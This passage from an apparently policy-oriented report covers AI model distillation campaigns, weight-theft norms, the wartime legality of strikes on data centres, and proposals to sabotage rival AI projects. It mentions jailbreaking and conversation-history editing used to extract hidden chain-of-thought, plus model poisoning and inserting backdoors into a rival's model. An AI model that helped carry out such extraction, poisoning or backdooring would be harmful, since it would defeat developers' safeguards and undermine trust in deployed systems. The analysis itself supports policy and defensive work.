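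Other American developers made similar complaints. OpenAI said it had also been a victim, and Google described a campaign of 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare.

The US government took up the complaints in April. A House committee voted 43–0 to advance the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, as IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* reports. The bill would require the government to assess such campaigns, publish a list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The next day the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, issued a memo accusing entities based mainly in China of using proxy accounts and "jailbreaking techniques to expose proprietary information", as quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. Jailbreaking means tricking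 a model into ignoring its restrictions.

On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the agencies found the companies had obtained billions of tokens through millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. They also inferred from the scale that distillation was a critical part of China's industrial policy on AI, according to CyberScoop. Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) notes that by October the US government had not put any of the companies on its main export blacklist over distillation.

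MOFCOM, China's commerce ministry, replied on 27 July, soon after Moonshot released a strong new model, Kimi K3. It said the accusations had no basis in fact or law and pointed out that Chinese models were coming out at nearly the same time as the leading American ones. This implies that there was little time to copy them, although MiniMax's quick switch suggests that a distiller does not need long. The ministry added that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* observes that the statement flatly denies the distillation while arguing that everyone does it.

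In a second reply, on 9 September, the Ministry of Commerce called distillation a "neutral technical method" and accused Washington of portraying a common practice as an attack. According to Sinocism's translation, *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), the ministry criticised American developers for imposing unfair terms on users, such as broad geographic restrictions. It threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, but offered to discuss the matter in a planned dialogue between the two governments.

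Both governments accept that distillation can be legitimate, so their disagreement is about permission. The Chinese models in question are openly available, whereas Anthropic forbids the use of Claude in China. This difference weakens China's charge of double standards, which would be stronger against an American company that had broken a Chinese developer's terms.

### Whether querying a model is an attack

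In ordinary distillation, a customer trains a model on a service's answers to the customer's questions. This may breach a contract, but the customer hasn't broken into the service, which is answering questions as its owner intended, and a breach of contract isn't usually considered a cyberattack. High traffic alone is also weak evidence of distillation because, as eSecurity Planet points out, large business users can generate the same sort of traffic.

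The campaigns Anthropic described went further. Opening thousands of accounts under false identities is deception, and using stolen credentials would be a crime in most countries. Some of the companies also tried to extract the model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it produces before answering, which developers often hide. Obtaining something the owner has concealed is closer to a breach of confidentiality than collecting the answers that every customer sees.

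Even these acts fit the UN norms badly. Norms (f) and (i) do not apply, for the same reasons as with stolen weights. Norm (c) concerns internationally wrongful acts, and violating a company's terms of service is not one. The 2015 pledge covers only what a government conducts or supports, so a government that was merely aware of the campaigns would not have broken it.

The Center for Data Innovation's *How to fix the AI model theft bill* (2026) supports the House bill overall but similarly argues that its definition of model extraction is too broad because it relies heavily on violations of terms of service. Such a definition would be worse in a norm between states, because a private company could change what counted as a hostile act by rewriting its terms.

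A norm on theft should therefore exclude ordinary queries, including unwelcome ones. It could cover states that direct the use of stolen credentials or break through technical protections to reach hidden material. Governments could leave the rest to contract law, trade policy and developers' own defences.

### What states could agree to

**Banning theft for commercial gain.** States could restate the G20 commitment and specify that trade secrets include model weights. The Strategist's *Economic espionage in the AI age demands new responses* favours building on that commitment to make clear that AI "does not create a grey-zone exemption". The main powers have already accepted the principle, so nobody would have to concede anything new. But any thief could cite a model's military value as an excuse, and the presumption suggested above would help only after a product had appeared. The record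 since 2015 also gives little reason to expect the most important parties to comply.

A different rule would ban the theft of any model above a set level of danger, whatever the thief's purpose. It might cover, for example, a model that could substantially help someone build a biological weapon. States have a common interest in such a rule because a stolen copy without safeguards could leak again, to criminals or terrorists who threaten the thief as well. But the most dangerous models are also the ones rivals most want. A government would have to give up spying on the systems it feared, while their owner remained free to use them.

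The threshold would also be awkward to set. If the developer tested its own model, other states would have to trust the result, and announcing it would show spies which model to steal. Regulators have often used training compute as a substitute for such tests, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes. Compute is easier to check, but developers keep getting more capability from the same amount, so a fixed threshold would soon miss dangerous models.

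**Protecting data in critical infrastructure.** China proposed a third kind of limit at the Global Mechanism in July 2026, reviving an idea from its 2021 proposals. According to the United Nations transcript, it asked for a norm against states damaging other countries' critical infrastructure or stealing key data from it. It named energy, transport, water, finance, public services and e-government as sectors, but not AI developers. The norm would therefore protect weights only if the victim state had designated the developer's systems as critical infrastructure and the weights counted as key data.

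This proposal has no test of commercial purpose, which avoids the problem of proving intent but makes the norm much broader than the 2015 pledge. It would cover a spy who copied a ministry's files from a government cloud, and few intelligence services would accept that. China's critics would also point to the accusations against China. But those accusations could be a reason to take up the proposal, since a government that had sponsored the norm would find it awkward to defend breaching it.

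Any new norm would face resistance in the same forum. South Korea, Portugal and the Pacific Islands Forum wanted to concentrate on the eleven existing norms, and Vanuatu called the task "observance, not expansion". Brazil thought states could work on both existing and new norms if there was consensus. Thailand was open to new norms but warned against using them for technological exclusion. Many countries might make the same complaint about a rule protecting the models of a few rich companies.

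Governments could accept that states will spy and let developers protect themselves. Recent experience with distillation supports this approach, which needs no treaty or proof of state involvement. Anthropic tightened its defences in October 2026, for instance by preventing users from editing a conversation's history to extract reasoning. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites an unnamed source who said that increasingly effective safeguards had helped to delay Z.AI's next flagship model.

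Distillation is an imperfect comparison for weight theft, however, because a thief needs to copy the weights only once. A distiller has to keep querying the model, so the developer can monitor the queries, learn from them and cut off access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. Companies are unlikely to provide that level of security on their own, since the most expensive protections mainly benefit the public rather than the company that pays for them.

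States could instead each promise to make developers in their territory protect the weights of dangerous models to an agreed standard. This would guard against theft by criminals and disloyal employees as well as foreign spies, and a government could do it without first proving who had attacked whom. Of the possible commitments, this one requires the least trust at the outset.

Standards usually start from a 2024 study by RAND, an American research organisation, which defined five security levels. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 5 should stop the most determined operations by the most capable states. In September 2024 Belfield wrote that no company met level 3. By the time of the 2026 safety report, some developers had committed to protecting weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, but others had made no public commitment.

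RAND and the security company Irregular published a follow-up in July 2026. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere to rank what the field should do next. Their ten most important priorities include three that would help with a standard for weights:

- confidential computing, which keeps weights and other sensitive material inside a protected part of the hardware while the model runs;
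- a tamper-resistant hardware module built to hold weights;
- protocols for auditing the security of AI companies.

The top priority was a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI, which raises the question of retaliation. Gekker and colleagues disclose that Irregular sells security assessments and could profit from several of the recommendations, although RAND put the paper through independent review. The list also shows that developers cannot yet buy products to meet much of a high security standard.

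The main objection to a shared duty is that states would struggle to check one another's compliance without exposing their defences. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping a model's weights in a few physical locations, with security that another party can verify. Protection against the most capable states could take many years to develop, and confining the weights conflicts with companies' practice of running copies in several countries. The burden would also be uneven, because a developer that publishes its weights has nothing to secure. Many leading Chinese developers publish theirs, while most leading American ones do not.

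Rivals might still cooperate on the standard itself. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) concludes that verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable areas for cooperation. A standard for securing weights would be one such protocol. The paper notes that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

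Some security measures for weights resemble those locks. Requiring two employees to approve any copying of the weights, or limiting how much data can leave a server in a day, helps everyone and reveals little about a particular site. Detailed designs for protected hardware are riskier to share because a rival could search them for flaws, and Bucknall and colleagues warn that a partner might plant a backdoor in anything the two sides built together. The American and Chinese governments could start the AI dialogue they have agreed to hold with a published list of basic measures, and leave each side to build its own hardware.

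## When data centres become targets in war

In 2026 Iran, Russia and Ukraine struck data centres with drones or missiles, and the United States or Israel apparently did so too. The UN norms don't cover physical strikes, but governments that consider a cloud company's servers a fair target for drones will find it hard to argue that hacking them is off limits. The law of armed conflict also covers cyberattacks that form part of a war, and it applies the same tests to them as to drone strikes. In wartime, those tests largely determine whether a cyber operation breaches international law, which is one of the conditions for violating norm (f).

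### The strikes of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. The next day, Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis by Michael Schmitt and Klaudia Klonowska. Another drone soon damaged a third Amazon site, in Bahrain, apparently by landing nearby. The attacks caused fires and power cuts, and firefighting did further damage. People in the Emirates lost access to banking and food-delivery apps. UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026) calls the attacks the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centres.

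Iranian state television said the Revolutionary Guards had attacked the data centres "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence activities. In September Amazon concluded that it could not restore data stored only at two of the sites, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Most customers had resumed work elsewhere using backups or surviving copies.

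On 11 March a missile hit the Tehran data centre of Bank Sepah, a state-run bank that the United States has long accused of financing Iran's missile programme. American or Israeli forces apparently fired it, according to a Jerusalem Post report that Georgia Tech cites. At the end of March, Iranian state media said Iran would target American companies, including Microsoft, Google and Nvidia. A drone reportedly struck an Amazon site in Bahrain on 1 April, and Iranian state media reported an attack on an Oracle site in Dubai on 2 April.

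Russia launched a series of strikes on Ukrainian data centres in late September, and its defence ministry gave military reasons for them. On 25 September the ministry said that a DataGroup site in Kyiv processed and transmitted intelligence for the Ukrainian armed forces, according to the state outlet Sputnik's *Russia Hits DataGroup Data Center in Kiev Providing Ukraine Intel* (2026). Two days later it said that Omega Telecom sites and those of the mobile operator Kyivstar had supplied soldiers with fast internet, and joked that the soldiers were now on a "digital detox", according to Xinhua's *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military* (2026). On 6 October it named four more sites, describing them as "used in the interests of the Ukrainian armed forces", according to Sputnik's *Russia Hits Data Centers in Major Ukrainian Cities* (2026). By 8 October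 Russian forces had damaged or destroyed data centres owned by at least eight companies, according to Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox’* (2026).

Between 8 and 11 October, Ukrainian drones hit three of the six data centres of Yandex, Russia's largest technology company. Two of them stopped working. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) reports that customers could not reach their money, taxi apps failed as far away as Kyrgyzstan, and services that people with diabetes use to monitor their blood sugar had problems. Repairs will reportedly take months, according to RFE/RL's *How Ukraine's Strikes On Data Centers Disrupted Taxis, Shopping, And Business*. President Volodymyr Zelensky said "We hit back" with the first strike because Russia had been hitting Ukraine's data centres.

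The damaged sites also housed three supercomputers that Yandex uses to train AI models. They use American chips that Russia will struggle to replace, but the Council on Foreign Relations expects little effect on the global AI race because Russia is years behind. On 14 October a Ukrainian drone attack on the city of Balakovo killed one person and damaged a data centre that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was building for about 120,000 servers, according to The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia’s largest Sberbank data center* (2026). The bank said its services were running normally.

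### What makes a data centre a lawful target

The law of armed conflict treats every object as either a civilian object or a military objective, and armies may attack only military objectives. The same rules apply to both sides, whichever started the war. An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or disabling it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A data centre's status usually depends on how the armed forces use it or plan to use it.

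Schmitt and Klonowska think the first part is fairly easy to satisfy. A data centre would pass if it stores military intelligence, supports the planning of operations or runs military AI, but not if it only holds personnel files on civilian park rangers. A contract between the owner and an army is not enough, because the building itself must serve the armed forces. Amazon shares a large Pentagon cloud contract with three other companies, but this alone did not make its sites in the Gulf military objectives.

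American rules generally require cloud contractors to keep military data in the United States or on US bases unless an official authorises an exception. Armies also want computing power close to the fighting to reduce delays. For both reasons, Schmitt and Klonowska think any military use of the Gulf sites is more likely to have involved running AI than storing data. No public evidence shows that any army used the sites for either purpose.

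The second part of the test requires that destroying the site bring a concrete advantage. Destroying one site brings only a small advantage if the enemy keeps copies of its data at others. Past use does not count, so a data centre that trained a targeting model last year and now serves only shops is a civilian object, because destroying it would not affect the model, which the army runs elsewhere. A site where an army is still training or updating such a model could qualify as a military objective.

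An attacker often cannot be sure what a building is for. The prevailing rule is to presume it is civilian unless the available information indicates otherwise. How much certainty a commander needs depends on the value of the target, the probability that it is military, and the harm to civilians if the commander is wrong.

The commander must settle the question before attacking. An army may not bomb a building to find out what it does, so the reason given on Iranian television does not justify the strikes. Schmitt and Klonowska think it more likely that Iran suspected military use, in which case the legality of the strikes depends partly on how good its information was. If the sites had no military use and almost certainly never would have, the strikes were unlawful.

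### Buildings that serve both soldiers and civilians

Many data centres have both military and civilian customers. Under the prevailing view, the military use makes the whole building a military objective. In *The Kerch Strait Bridge Attack, Retaliation, and International Law*, published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, Milanovic and Schmitt apply this reasoning to Russia's bridge to Crimea. They argue that any military use is enough, even if civilians use the bridge too.

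The Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* argues that lawyers must separately assess a data centre's building and support systems, its servers and network equipment, and its data and applications, rather than treat the centre as a single object. Under this approach, a rack of civilian servers does not become a target merely because a military rack stands in the same hall.

Even when a target is lawful, the rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule on precautions also requires the attacker to take all feasible steps to avoid or reduce that harm. Governments and lawyers disagree about whether damage to the civilian parts of a shared building counts as civilian harm under these rules.

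The United States and Israel hold that damage to the civilian parts of a data centre that is a military target does not count as civilian harm, at least where an attacker could not hit one part without damaging the rest. On this view, destroying a thousand civilian servers in such a building would add nothing to the civilian harm. According to Schmitt and Klonowska, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues instead that an attacker must count damage to the civilian parts and try to spare them.

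The American and Israeli view is simpler, since a pilot cannot aim at one rack. The ICRC's view is better suited to cloud computing, in which a small military customer can share a building with thousands of civilian ones. Without it, a single army contract could remove nearly all the legal weight of the civilian customers' equipment.

Under both views, the attacker must consider foreseeable injuries and deaths outside the building, such as those of patients whose hospital loses its systems, but need not consider inconvenience. Yandex customers who couldn't order a taxi or pay for a meal were only inconvenienced, unless the payment problem lasted long enough to cause severe hunger. People with diabetes who lost their glucose monitoring were at risk of physical harm, so a planner who knew that the service ran at Yandex would have had to consider them.

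But planners often don't know which services a data centre hosts, because operators keep this secret to deter thieves and saboteurs. The secrecy also makes it harder for an attacker to foresee which civilians depend on the building. As with norm (f), a government can weaken the excuse of ignorance by announcing in advance which kinds of service depend on its data centres.

### Whether data is an object

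The rules on targeting protect civilian "objects". A drone that burns a server damages an object, but malware can erase all the data on it and leave the machine working. The legality of such an operation may depend on whether the data itself is an object.

The *Tallinn Manual* reports that most of its experts did not consider data an object under the law of war, because data is intangible and an object in the ordinary sense is something one can see and touch. Israel has also said that only tangible things can be objects under the present law. In the majority's view, a cyber operation counts as an attack if it injures people or damages physical things. Many of the experts would also count an operation that stops equipment from working until someone replaces parts of it.

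Other lawyers reply that societies now keep many of their most important records only in digital form. An army that burned a city's paper land registry would be attacking a civilian object, and it would be strange if scanning the registry removed that protection. France accepts that civilian data such as bank and medical records is protected. The ICRC argues that leaving essential civilian data unprotected would be hard to reconcile with the purpose of the law. It also considers disabling a computer to be an attack, whether or not the machine is physically damaged.

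Customers who kept their only copies of data at the two sites worst hit in the Amazon strikes lost that data permanently. Had Iranian hackers deleted the same files without damaging the buildings, the customers would have suffered the same loss, but on the narrow reading the deletion might not have counted as an attack. The same would apply to malware that erased an AI developer's weights and checkpoints.

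If every piece of data were an object, as the broad reading holds, deleting an enemy blogger's post or altering one entry in a civilian database could count as an attack on a civilian object. Armies have long interfered with enemy communications in minor ways, and few governments would accept a rule that made all of this unlawful. Protecting only data whose loss would seriously harm civilians, as the ICRC suggests, avoids most of the problem. This narrower rule would clearly cover hospital records, which many lawyers think already have the special legal protection given to medical services, but it might not cover the weights of a commercial chatbot.

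### When a cyberattack does less harm

If damage to the civilian parts of a building counts as civilian harm, an attacker must look for a way to gain the same military advantage with less of that damage. Schmitt and Klonowska suggest that a cyber operation could block an army's access to intelligence stored in a data centre or disable particular servers. A missile would probably start a fire and destroy the rest of the data centre.

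This possibility may also weaken the American and Israeli view. The argument for ignoring the civilian parts is strongest when an attacker cannot hit one part of a building without damaging the others. That is true of a missile, but a hacker with good access can shut down one customer's machines and leave the next customer's running. It would therefore be hard to justify treating a data centre as a single target in a cyber operation.

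A cyber operation can also settle doubts about the target. Iran could have tried to enter the Amazon sites' networks to learn what the sites were used for. Spying of this kind is not an attack under the law of armed conflict, and it might have shown that the sites had no military customers.

Cyberattacks are not always less harmful than physical attacks. The intruders at the Russian hosting company Beget reached many customers' servers through shared management software. Malware in such software can erase data at several sites at once, whereas a missile would destroy one building. Malware can also spread further than its makers intended. A cyberattack is more likely to be the less harmful choice if it is limited to identified military servers, its effects are reversible and the attacker has tested it.

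The attacker must also be able to carry out the digital operation. Precautions need only be feasible, and an army without access to a network cannot be expected to gain it at short notice. A state that wants a precise digital option on the first day of a war may therefore have to break into foreign data centres in peacetime. Under Interface's red flags, such hidden access would count as irresponsible. A peacetime norm against it would probably make data centres safer overall, but an army that followed the norm might have only missiles to use against them when war came.

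### One building judged under each view

Suppose a hall contains 2,000 servers. Sixty of them run a model that searches drone footage for targets for an army at war. The rest hold the accounts of two banks and the patient records of three hospitals. The enemy knows this from reliable information. It considers a missile, a cyberattack on the sixty military servers, and malware that would wipe every server.

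If an army runs an AI model on sixty of the servers in a data centre hall, those servers are enough to make the hall a military objective under the prevailing view, which sets no minimum share of military use. The military advantage of destroying the hall depends on whether the army can run the model elsewhere. If it can switch to another site in ten minutes, the advantage is small.

| Method | American and Israeli view | ICRC's view |
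|---|---|---|
| Missile that destroys the hall | The civilian servers do not count, but people in and near the hall do, and so do patients | The civilian servers count as well, and the attacker must use a narrower method if one is feasible |
| Cyberattack on the sixty servers | Lawful, with little or no civilian harm to weigh | Lawful, and required instead of the missile if it would work as well |
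| Malware that wipes all the servers | Hard to justify as an attack on an indivisible object, but lost records may not count because data is not an object for Israel | Lost bank and hospital records count if they are essential civilian data |

The harm to patients may well matter more than which view is adopted. If the hospitals have no other copy of their records and the enemy can foresee that patients will die, a missile strike that interrupts the army's work for ten minutes would be excessive under either view. If the hospitals can work from backups and the army has nowhere else to run its model, both views might allow the strike.

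The two views differ in cases between these extremes. Suppose the hospitals have backups and the army would need a day to move its model. Under the American and Israeli view, there is little civilian harm to weigh against a day's advantage, provided nobody is in or near the hall. Under the ICRC's view, the attacker must also ask whether a day's advantage justifies destroying 1,940 civilian servers, and explain why it could not disable the other sixty by digital means. Under both views, late payments alone do not count as harm to the banks' customers.

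### The Russian and Ukrainian justifications

Milanovic and Schmitt (2026), in *Data Centers as Military Objectives*, examine four legal questions that the Russian and Ukrainian strikes raise. The pro-Kremlin outlet ANNA News (2026) reports their view that Ukraine's strikes may breach the law of armed conflict because Ukraine did not show that the sites had a military use. The outlet, which has an obvious interest in faulting Ukraine, presents the breach as definite in its headline and mentions only Ukraine in its summary, although Milanovic and Schmitt discuss both countries' justifications.

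An attacker has no general duty to publish its intelligence, so Ukraine's silence does not prove that the strikes were unlawful, but it does prevent outsiders from applying the test. Zelensky had given a reason relevant to the test for earlier strikes on Russian warehouses, which he said supplied drone components. An analysis in Just Security notes that the warehouses would have been lawful targets if this was true. For the Yandex strikes, he said only that Ukraine was responding to Russian strikes.

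Retaliation does not make a civilian object lawful to attack. The law of armed conflict once gave states considerable room for reprisals, which are unlawful acts meant to force an enemy back to obeying the law. But Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the 1977 treaty that sets out the targeting rules, forbids reprisals against civilian objects, and both Russia and Ukraine have joined it. Whether Ukraine could lawfully attack the Yandex sites therefore depends on whether they were military objectives, not on earlier Russian strikes. Russia has also used retaliation as a defence. When its forces attacked Ukraine's power grid, President Vladimir Putin asked "who started it?" The Lieber Institute's *Reprisals in International Humanitarian Law* (2023) rejects that defence.

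Retaliation may still have had some practical effect. Sputnik's *Russian Armed Forces Hit 5 Ukrainian Data Centers* (2026) lists five Ukrainian data centres that Russia struck in October, and the defence ministry had announced four of those strikes before the first strike on Yandex. This is weak evidence of restraint because the count relies on the ministry's own announcements and Russia may have run short of targets.

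Russia's stated reasons are better in form. Schmitt and Klonowska list processing intelligence as an example of an effective contribution to military action, and carrying soldiers' internet traffic could be another. The statement of 6 October was much vaguer, since hosting a recruitment page might count as serving the army's "interests". Even a true and specific reason would only establish that a site was a military objective. Kyivstar is Ukraine's biggest mobile operator, so Russia also had to weigh the foreseeable harm to civilians.

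Some possible justifications for the Ukrainian strikes are economic. *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) places the strikes in a wider campaign to weaken Russia's economy by hitting infrastructure that its largest businesses need. In Schmitt's view, economic or psychological gains do not count as a military advantage, and an attacker must judge each target separately, according to the Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law*. Evidence that an army used one Yandex site would therefore not justify an attack on the other two.

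The United States interprets military objectives more broadly and includes some objects that sustain a war effort, such as oil facilities whose exports pay for it. The Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Attacks on Oil Infrastructure and the “War-Sustaining” Debate* describes a long dispute over targets that contribute only money to a war. If governments accepted the broad reading, the data centre of almost any large bank or technology company in a country at war could become a lawful target. The narrow reading would protect Bank Sepah's site unless Iran's armed forces used it for something more directly military than finance.

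The Sberbank site was unfinished, so an attack on it could be lawful only because of its planned use. CNA's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data centre in attack on AI ambitions* (2026) describes the strike as aimed at Russia's AI ambitions, but holding back a rival's AI industry is not in itself a military advantage. Ukraine would have needed good reason to believe Russia's armed forces were going to use the building. Training campuses raise a similar difficulty under norm (f).

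Zelensky also said that there were fewer bots on social media after the Yandex strikes, but others soon disputed this. Even if he was right, stopping propaganda is a doubtful reason for an attack. After NATO bombed Serbian state television in 1999, a committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal questioned whether stopping propaganda would have been enough by itself to justify the bombing.

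### What the defender owes its own civilians

A state must also protect the civilians under its control from the effects of enemy attacks, as far as feasible. For data centres, this mainly means keeping military computing away from civilian computing. Schmitt and Klonowska consider several ways to do this. The most thorough is for the armed forces to use their own sites. South Korea moved more than a thousand military computer systems into a data centre run by its defence ministry, according to War on the Rocks. When North Korea attacked that data centre in 2017, civilian data and services were unaffected.

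An army that needs a commercial supplier can ask for separate buildings. Amazon makes self-contained modular data centres for the Pentagon that can operate away from the company's civilian sites. If an army cannot avoid sharing a building, it can at least choose one that doesn't run systems for hospitals or banks. Separating customers only in software is much less useful, because it may help a careful hacker spare the civilian machines but doesn't protect them from a missile.

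Keeping military computing separate from civilian computing is expensive, and AI makes it more so. Israel argues that commercial clouds give its forces advanced chips and storage that state-owned data centres could not provide. The duty to separate the two extends only to what is practicable, and armies may take military success into account, so a government with access to only one large AI cluster could reasonably say it has no alternative to sharing it. That argument is less persuasive for ordinary work such as email and payroll, which an army can run on modest equipment of its own.

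A military that uses data centres abroad can also expose the host country to attack. The Israeli military reportedly stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands, until the company cut off the unit involved in 2025. An enemy that bombed those servers would have been attacking a state outside the war. A cyberattack might have seemed less provocative, but it could still have disrupted services for Dutch civilians. A host government therefore has good reason to ask cloud companies whether foreign armed forces use the data centres on its territory.

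Some precautions must come years before a war, because large data centre campuses are expensive to build and impossible to move. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026) argue in *Data Centers at War* that peacetime decisions about where to build data centres and how to protect them may determine the risks to civilians once fighting starts. The explosion in Balakovo occurred in an industrial zone with a heat and power plant and a local electricity grid facility, and several nearby houses lost power. A planning authority could keep sites that may host military work away from homes and the equipment that supplies those homes.

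Backups in another region also protect civilians, by reducing the harm when an attack succeeds. Most of Amazon's customers recovered, which shows how much such backups help. Storing backups abroad may create legal problems for countries that require banks or ministries to keep their data at home, and those countries might consider allowing an encrypted copy abroad.

If the defender fails in these duties, the attacker must still obey the rules on proportionality and precautions. An army that places its targeting model next to a hospital's records puts patients at risk, but they remain civilians, and the attacker must count the harm to them.

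### Putting data centres off limits

The digital rights organisation SMEX argues that data centres should never be lawful targets. Its case is stronger for data centres than for most buildings that soldiers and civilians share, because an outsider can rarely tell who uses a given site, and destroying it may affect hospitals, banks and airports in several countries. Attackers' estimates of civilian harm may therefore be little better than guesses.

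SMEX also calls on governments, operators and their customers to take precautions so that data centres do not become lawful targets, and thereby concedes that they can under present law. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) accepts that a data centre which materially sustains military operations may be a military objective, but finds no public proof that the Amazon sites did so.

Complete immunity would also give armies a strong reason to move their most valuable computing into civilian data centres. An enemy whose soldiers were being killed with the help of a model running there would probably not respect the rule for long. Even hospitals, which have some of the strongest protection in the law of armed conflict, can lose it if a party uses them to harm the enemy and ignores a warning to stop.

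Recent practice is also evidence against a norm protecting data centres. *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War* (OBrien, 2026) predicts that from now on states will see data centres as effective and legitimate targets and will attack them even in conflicts short of war. This is one commentator's forecast and may be too pessimistic. Frequent attacks do not make a practice lawful, and Iran, Russia and Ukraine all gave reasons for what they did, though some of the reasons were poor. Other governments can still reject the claim that a data centre is a legitimate target merely because the enemy struck one first.

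A more realistic form of immunity would cover only data centres with no military customers. Existing law already protects these, but an agreement could make that protection more reliable by identifying the sites in advance and giving the enemy a way to check them. The ICRC has been developing a digital emblem, a machine-readable counterpart of the red cross, to mark the computer systems of medical and humanitarian organisations. The emblem would help a hacker recognise a hospital's servers in a shared hall, but a drone pilot would need to know that the whole building had no military customers. A cloud company could vouch for that only if it knew what its customers were doing and was willing to disclose it.

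## Proposals to threaten sabotage of rival AI projects

The strikes of 2026 took place during wars already under way. Some strategists think governments should also be ready to attack AI projects in peacetime, to stop a rival from building a system powerful enough to dominate everyone else. A norm against attacks on AI infrastructure would rule this out, so its drafters need to answer these strategists' argument.

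*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, contains the best-known version of the idea. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call the idea mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower dared to launch a nuclear attack because the other could still destroy it in return.

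### The case for threatening sabotage

The argument concerns superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If only one state had it, that state might invent weapons faster than anyone could respond, including ones that could disable its rivals' nuclear forces. If the state lost control of the system, its rivals would also be in danger. They would therefore have reason to stop the project whether or not they expected the state to keep control.

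Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a colleague at the Center for AI Safety, answered critics that September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argue that the danger is greatest during an "intelligence recursion", when AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation builds the next. A lead of a few months, which matters little today, could then become overwhelming.

The proposed responses escalate gradually, which gives the rival a chance to back down. A state would first spy on its rival's project, then sabotage it covertly, for example by degrading a training run. If the rival continued, the state would move to open cyberattacks, then to physical strikes on data centres, and finally to threats against things unrelated to AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds model poisoning and attacks on the chip supply chain to the possible steps.

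Hendrycks and Khoja think such attacks are feasible because the largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, and security at most AI companies is lax. For the threat to keep the peace, each side must be able to see what the other is doing and to disrupt it. The two sides should also discuss which projects would provoke a response, and avoid hardening their own projects so heavily that they appear to be seeking dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues propose putting data centres in remote areas, where an attack would kill fewer civilians.

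Under MAIM, a state attacks before its rival has the weapon, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They hope the arrangement would hold for some years, until states could replace it with one based on inspections. They also argue that frightened governments will resort to sabotage anyway, so it is better to give them escalating steps to follow than to let them improvise.

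### Seeing a breakthrough and stopping it

A government can count a rival's chips and data centres more easily than it can learn about a new algorithm. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives the example of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 and had needed much less infrastructure than leading American models. A government might miss a breakthrough of this kind, or it might sabotage a harmless project because it saw a rival stockpiling chips for an ordinary national cloud service.

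Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from automated research to superintelligence at months or years, which leaves time to respond. They add that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is true, but a policy of sabotage would lead a government that overestimates its rival to attack, when it might otherwise just spend more on its own research.

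*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, argues that the plan is partly circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give a state the leverage to demand inspections. But the threat is convincing only if the state can tell when its rival has gone too far, which may require those same inspections.

Even a well-timed attack might not achieve much. Developers monitor training runs closely and can return to a checkpoint saved before the sabotage. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games that the essay describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects but didn't stop them. Michael Mazarr of RAND doubts that physical attacks would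 do better. He writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

Delaney's December 2025 review of the debate, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, points out in MAIM's favour that AI computing is still concentrated in a small number of places. An attacker might also succeed without destroying anything. If China inserted a backdoor into an American model, or merely claimed to have done so, the US military might not dare to use the model for sensitive work.

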